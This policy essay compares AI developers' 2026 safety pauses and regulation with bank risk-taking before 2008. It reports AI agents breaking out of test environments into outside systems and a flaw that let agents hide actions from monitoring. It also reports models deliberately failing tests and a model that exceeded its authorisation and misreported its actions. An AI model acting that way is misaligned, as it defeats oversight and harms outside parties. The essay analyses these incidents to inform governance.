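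Embedded evaluators take up some staff time and reduce a developer's secrecy, but they need not delay a product. A competitor would have to give up much more to copy a long pause. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its own policy, promising to try to match a competitor's better safeguard only where the cost is similar or lower. Restraint may therefore spread among developers only when it requires little sacrifice.

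### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training in 2026. In July, agents running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

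In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found several ways to do so, including by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving this work to offline environments.

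OpenAI itself decided when its repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that their earlier review had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

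Anthropic also halted some of its work after its models broke into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. In a post of 31 August, it wrote that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These pauses count against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible, but they were short. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, or 7% of a year, and neither stopped all of its work. Both companies also paused in response to incidents, whereas Toronto-Dominion left structured products before they had caused a crisis.

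OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is stronger evidence. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI gave up a release it could have sold while its main competitor was preparing to list on the stock market. But business customers would not want a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for waiting.

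### What waiting cost OpenAI

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. On 17 November it launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after shelving the earlier model. Its competitors had not waited. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on a general index, as Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports. These are the November scores on that index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles:

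| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | about 57 |

GPT-6 Astra shared first place with a Claude model in early September, on an older version of the index. By November it was behind both competitors, and its successor moved OpenAI up only to second. OpenAI also cut its prices for standard use by 20%.

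Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored, so the table cannot show how much shelving it contributed to OpenAI falling behind. OpenAI might have fallen behind anyway. It also recovered quickly on some measures. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. The two-month delay seems to have weakened OpenAI's position somewhat but not its ability to compete, whereas Wells Fargo lost market share for about five years.

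Investors' reactions are hard to interpret. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and had postponed its stock market listing until the following year, but gives no reason for the postponement. Anthropic's stock market debut was days away when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

### Revenue as a test

If less restraint brought faster growth, the least restrained developer should have gained the most revenue. AI companies usually publish annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, this figure is higher than its revenue over the past year.

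| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | OpenAI's finance chief |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | OpenAI's finance chief |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | Start of 2025 | About $1 billion | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | Over $5 billion | Anthropic |
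| Anthropic | July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |

Axios published OpenAI's September figure, and Reuters published Anthropic's July figure. The September figure is especially uncertain because it would mean OpenAI had added nearly $30 billion in about seven weeks. The two reports may have measured different things.

By any of these figures, Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI. Its revenue rose about 13-fold between August 2025 and July 2026. Even if the Reuters source gave a July figure twice the true one, the increase would be more than sixfold. OpenAI's revenue rose at most 3.5-fold between the end of 2025 and September 2026. Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, which means they roughly tripled in three months.

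For most of that time, Anthropic had the stricter written policy. It had promised to pause if its safeguards fell short, while OpenAI's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards in response to a rival. Anthropic's revenue had already grown fivefold in the first eight months of 2025, so its looser policy of February 2026 cannot have started the growth. In Ireland, by contrast, Anglo lent most freely and grew while stricter banks fell behind.

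But a written policy is a poor measure of restraint. Anthropic's promise to pause had never forced it to stop selling a model, so it may have cost the company very little. Thomas claims that OpenAI had cut the time it spent testing models before release, which could save weeks without changing its written rules. A better measure would be how long each developer tests its models, or how many releases it delays or cancels, but companies do not publish these figures in a comparable form.

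Anthropic's growth also has other possible explanations. The company started from a much smaller base, and its models were popular with programmers. Some business customers may have chosen it because it seemed careful, in which case restraint would have helped it grow. New Century's growth was hard to interpret for a similar reason.

Another developer may be less constrained than either of these two. Thomas points out that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates work on risk. But membership is weak evidence of what a company does in practice, and xAI's revenue is hard to isolate because the company is now part of SpaceX. Google and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses.

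With so few AI developers, even good figures would not settle whether less restrained companies grow faster because of their lack of restraint. If restraint had no effect on growth, the less restrained of two companies would still grow faster half the time. Among three companies, the least restrained would grow fastest and the most restrained slowest one time in six. Meiselman and colleagues could look for a pattern across 407 banks, but among a handful of AI companies, differences in products, customers or luck could easily outweigh the effect of restraint. A more convincing test would need a natural experiment like the 2004 exemption of national banks.

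### The dispute over slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help improve their successors, and he proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could introduce whatever its competitors did. An agreement on pace requires other companies to join, so it faces the problem that Askell and colleagues described.

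Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow its pace, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Neither statement included a commitment to delay a particular model. Amodei's proposal also suited Anthropic in one respect, since a general slowdown tends to keep the leading companies ahead. A competitor further behind would have more to lose by accepting his argument, though it could still be right.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports him to some extent, because a company that sees a serious fault can hold back a product without an agreement. His argument is weaker when the danger is uncertain, or when the harm would fall mainly on people who are not customers.

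President Trump also rejected the idea. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI.

By mid-November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models. The outside evaluators could still make those models safer, but they do not limit how quickly a company develops the next one. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a pace and Meta did not join, they would face the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for changing its policy in February.

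## Where the comparison with banks fails, and which remedies carry over

Some differences between banks and AI developers make carelessness less profitable for a developer than it was for a bank, while others make its consequences harder to measure or repair.

### What a regulator can measure

An auditor can check a bank's leverage by comparing its assets with its equity, but there is no agreed way to measure AI safety. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts six post-2008 bank rules for AI developers, but concedes that nobody can audit a model's capability the way they would a balance sheet. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* adds that bank regulators can learn from past crises, whereas AI has no such history.

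To fill the gap, Mehta proposes three scores. One estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued aims its developer did not intend:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has 100 units of training compute and an autonomy of 0.9. If its developer keeps it in a sealed test environment, where its reach is only 0.01, its score is 0.9, compared with 45 if its reach were 0.5. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in a supposedly sealed test, so their score could have been very low just before they got out. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for highly capable models. With a minimum of 0.2, the sealed model's score would be 18, though nobody knows what the right minimum is.

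Another score counts the hours that experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent experts with better access. In Mehta's provisional weights, an hour of fully independent testing counts as 1 if the developer gives testers full access to the model's internals, and 0.2 if it gives them only the public version. The last score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Developers with worse scores would need tighter controls, much as banks with riskier assets need more capital.

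Banks have often made their assets look safer by choosing favourable risk models. The latest Basel rules limit this by preventing a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. AI has no trusted standard method on which to base such a floor. Mehta acknowledges the objection that such scores could look rigorous and give false assurance, and wants to test them in pilot exercises first.

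A further problem is that AI models, unlike loans, can behave differently when examined. Mehta cites experiments in which advanced models recognised a test and deliberately did badly on it.

Without a good measure of safety, customers cannot easily tell which AI developer is careful, and this makes competition more dangerous. Publishing numbers would not solve this alone, since banks published plenty before 2008 and investors still valued some of the riskiest banks highly.

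### How soon failures show

Subprime loans could look sound for years while house prices rose, but an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems can do visible damage within days, before its developer has gained much from carelessness. Early failures make it easier to correct a mistake, as they did for the bank in New England that dropped its bonus scheme after a year.

But some failures in 2026 took longer to discover. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found incidents of its own. A fault that appears only in rare situations could stay hidden much longer, and its developer could outgrow rivals in the meantime, as the leveraged banks did.

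The speed of AI development also leaves regulators less time to respond to a crisis. Big banks must hold enough cash to survive a 30-day crisis, which gives governments time to coordinate. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that a serious AI crisis would require a response within a day.

One remedy is to decide in advance when to stop. In *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, Hsu (2024), then acting head of the OCC, argued that competitive pressure tends to overwhelm judgment about when to slow growth. He proposed that banks set a checkpoint before moving from AI that supplies information to AI that assists staff, and another before letting AI act on its own.

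Anthropic's first safety framework contained a similar commitment, but the company replaced it when it expected competitors to carry on. If a company can change a checkpoint set in advance on its own, competition will probably lead it to do so.

### What a rescue could repair

In 2008, central banks lent to banks that had run short of cash, and stronger banks took over some of the failed ones. Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks the rescue worked partly because the crisis hit all the major economies, experts understood how it was spreading, and the necessary institutions already existed. An AI crisis might hurt one country much more than others, and experts might disagree about its cause.

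Mehta points out that AI also has no lender of last resort. A central bank can create money, but it may be impossible to retrieve a dangerous model once it has spread. The incidents at OpenAI were a small warning of this. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI wiped its agents' message board and restarted the tests, the agents built a new board within days.

Wells Fargo could buy Wachovia and absorb its losses because those losses were financial. Many AI failures will also be ones that a company can fix and pay for. But if a failed developer's model had caused more serious harm, a careful competitor could not undo it by buying the company. If the harm were large enough, there might be no careful developer left to buy the failed one. This is the strongest reason not to wait for a crash to remove the careless firms.

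### Who pays for a failure

Borrowers often liked loose lending terms, at least at first, because they could buy a house that a stricter lender would not finance. An AI customer has less reason to like a careless developer. If a coding agent deletes a company's files, the company may switch to another model the next day, so competition can reward developers who take care to prevent faults of this kind.

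It does much less to prevent harm to outsiders. Suppose a flaw would cost a developer's customers $10 million and other people $500 million, and fixing it would cost $50 million. If the developer loses only what its customers lose, it saves $40 million by leaving the flaw alone. Hugging Face was one such outsider, harmed by a test that OpenAI was running.

Even when a company is held responsible for a harm, it may not be the one best able to fix the problem. Hsu describes the case of Jake Moffat, who booked a flight because his grandmother had died. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a discount afterwards. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, but Hsu thinks the company running the underlying AI model was much better able to fix the problem.

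### A few developers in several countries

The heads of a few leading AI companies can meet in one room, so they could agree to slow down more easily than thousands of mortgage lenders could have agreed on a minimum down payment. But competition law may prevent such an agreement. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust lawsuits over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development.

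A government could set the common minimum itself, but only for companies it can regulate. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that countries face the same problem as companies, since each can slow only its own work.

Banks compete across borders too, and the Basel agreements show that countries can share minimum standards without a global regulator. Agreement may be harder for AI. Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, notes that financial supervisors after 2008 at least shared the goal of stability. But governments disagree about the goals of digital regulation, including how to weigh privacy and free expression against innovation.

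### What developers take from each other

A lender that copied a competitor's loan terms still made its own loans. AI developers copy each other's practices too, but they may also use the same training data, software or base model. Mehta treats these shared inputs as equivalent to the loans and shared investments that connected banks.

Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of having a particular flaw in its model. The chance that at least five of the models have it is about one in 16,000. If five of the developers build on the same model and inherit its flaws, the chance is at least 5%. Assuming independence in that case would be similar to the mistake the rating agencies made when they underestimated how likely mortgage securities were to fail together.

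A single developer may not notice that its competitors have the same flaw. Mehta proposes that developers report the flaws they find to a government office, which could see, for example, that the same trick had defeated the safeguards of two companies. Shared models could also make fixes easier to spread.

### How the remedies compare

A remedy can stop careless firms from gaining an advantage only if it binds every competitor, inspectors can tell whether firms comply, and firms can't easily escape it. The bank rules don't fully meet these conditions either.

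| Remedy | Whom it binds | What an inspector can check | An easy way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital rules | Banks in countries that adopt them | Assets and equity | Lending through firms that are not banks |
| Bank stress tests | The largest banks | Equity left after an imagined recession | Assets that look safe in the test |
| Bank supervision | All banks | Accounts and lending practices | A more lenient supervisor |
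| Outside AI evaluators | Developers that volunteer | Whatever the developer lets them see | Limiting access or ignoring the findings |
| AI safety cases | Nobody, unless a regulator requires them | The developer's argument and evidence | A one-sided argument |
| Illinois's audit law | The largest developers | Safety practices and incident reports | A federal law that overrides it |
| EU powers | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Documents, tests and the models themselves | Keeping a model out of the EU |
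| White House accord | Six companies, by their own promise | Whether auditors and committees exist | Breaking the promise |

Capital rules are the hardest to copy because they depend on measuring risk well. Stress tests have a closer equivalent in tests for dangerous abilities, but only if the model behaves the same way when tested as it does in use.

Supervision carries over best, because a supervisor can investigate problems that standard scores don't measure. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor with the power to stop a developer's work. For now, they ask developers only to publish who inside the company can stop a project and whether anyone has used or tested that power. A developer could easily do this alone, but that would not restrain a competitor that refused to publish.

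### Outside evaluators and safety cases

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

Evaluators may face the same pressure as the rating agencies did if the developer also chooses and pays them. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells this kind of assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors. California passed laws in autumn 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. This could keep out incompetent ones, but a developer might still pick the most lenient auditor that qualifies. A regulator could remove that choice by assigning auditors, much as American law makes state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same bank.

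A safety case is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that regulators could require one before a developer deploys a new frontier system. Regulators would begin with broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and write more specific rules as they learned what worked.

This approach suits a field without agreed measures, because the developer has to explain why its evidence is good enough. But the developer writes the argument itself, much as banks used their own risk models. It might argue that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon because the model failed the relevant tests. That argument doesn't hold if the model failed deliberately, so the regulator needs experts who can spot that possibility.

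### Illinois's audit law

Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law targets AI developers with over $500 million in annual revenue (CBS News, *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*). They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (FOX 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*). The law also requires annual audits by independent outsiders (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), starting in 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

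An audit can show whether a developer follows its own safety policy, but a company can comply fully with a weak policy. An audit at Countrywide could have caught loans that broke its guidelines, but it would not have stopped the company from widening those guidelines to match a competitor's.

A federal law could also override the state audits. As introduced in the House in July 2026, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. She had not released the full text of her proposal by the end of the month.

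The OCC's 2004 exemption of national banks shows the risk of overriding state laws, because no equally strict federal limits replaced them. A federal AI law that overrode state laws would at least treat all developers alike, but it could still lower the minimum standard for everyone. A federal law that let stricter state laws stand would allow Illinois to keep its audits.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to her changes. President Trump's administration has also opposed state rules. In February it called a proposed AI law in Utah "unfixable", and that bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

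Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, which would also override some state laws. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model might soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would bind Anthropic's largest competitors too, but a regulator that had to wait for evidence this strong might act too late.

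### The European Union's powers

The EU's rules carry the strongest legal powers of the AI remedies compared here. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer might accept a fine of 3% of a year's turnover, about 11 days of sales, in order to release a model early, but losing access to European customers would probably worry it more.

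The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their agents' escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents, but that her officials had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said investigations were possible.

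The AI Office may struggle to use these powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Mehta also notes that models a developer builds only for its own use remain largely outside formal regulation. Banks used a similar gap when they moved assets into separate companies. The gap matters more in AI because developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

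### The White House accord

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's owner SpaceX promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

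On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it harder to judge whether its standards are strict enough.

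The accord does not bind other developers, such as Microsoft or any Chinese company. A signatory that falls behind one of them could abandon its promises without breaking any law. Still, voluntary arrangements can lead to binding ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision also began by agreement, and the accord says its steps might become law "over time".

### Large firms and work elsewhere

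Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. This is plausible because fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $5 million audit would take 1% of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but only about 0.01% for one earning $40 billion.

One solution is to exempt small developers or ask less of them. The FRONTIER Act scales its requirements to a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But a small company can still be dangerous. Silicon Valley Bank was too small for the strictest supervision, but its failure in 2023 threatened the wider banking system (INSEAD Knowledge).

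Limits based on a model's size have a different weakness. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that earlier limits of this kind missed reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main stage. It recommends regulating the leading companies instead of particular models. That would also make it harder for developers to escape the rules by building a model just below the limit.

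Strict rules can also push work elsewhere. After 2008, some mortgage lending moved from banks to less regulated firms. According to INSEAD Knowledge, stricter rules have arguably made European banks less profitable than American ones. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned in December 2026 that smaller companies might withdraw from American states whose rules were too costly to follow (Keith 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

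The most advanced AI work is probably harder to move than a mortgage business, because it depends on huge data centres. Paech recommends making access to a market conditional on following its rules, so that a company gains less by moving. This works on a foreign developer that wants European customers, but not on one that is content to sell its models elsewhere.
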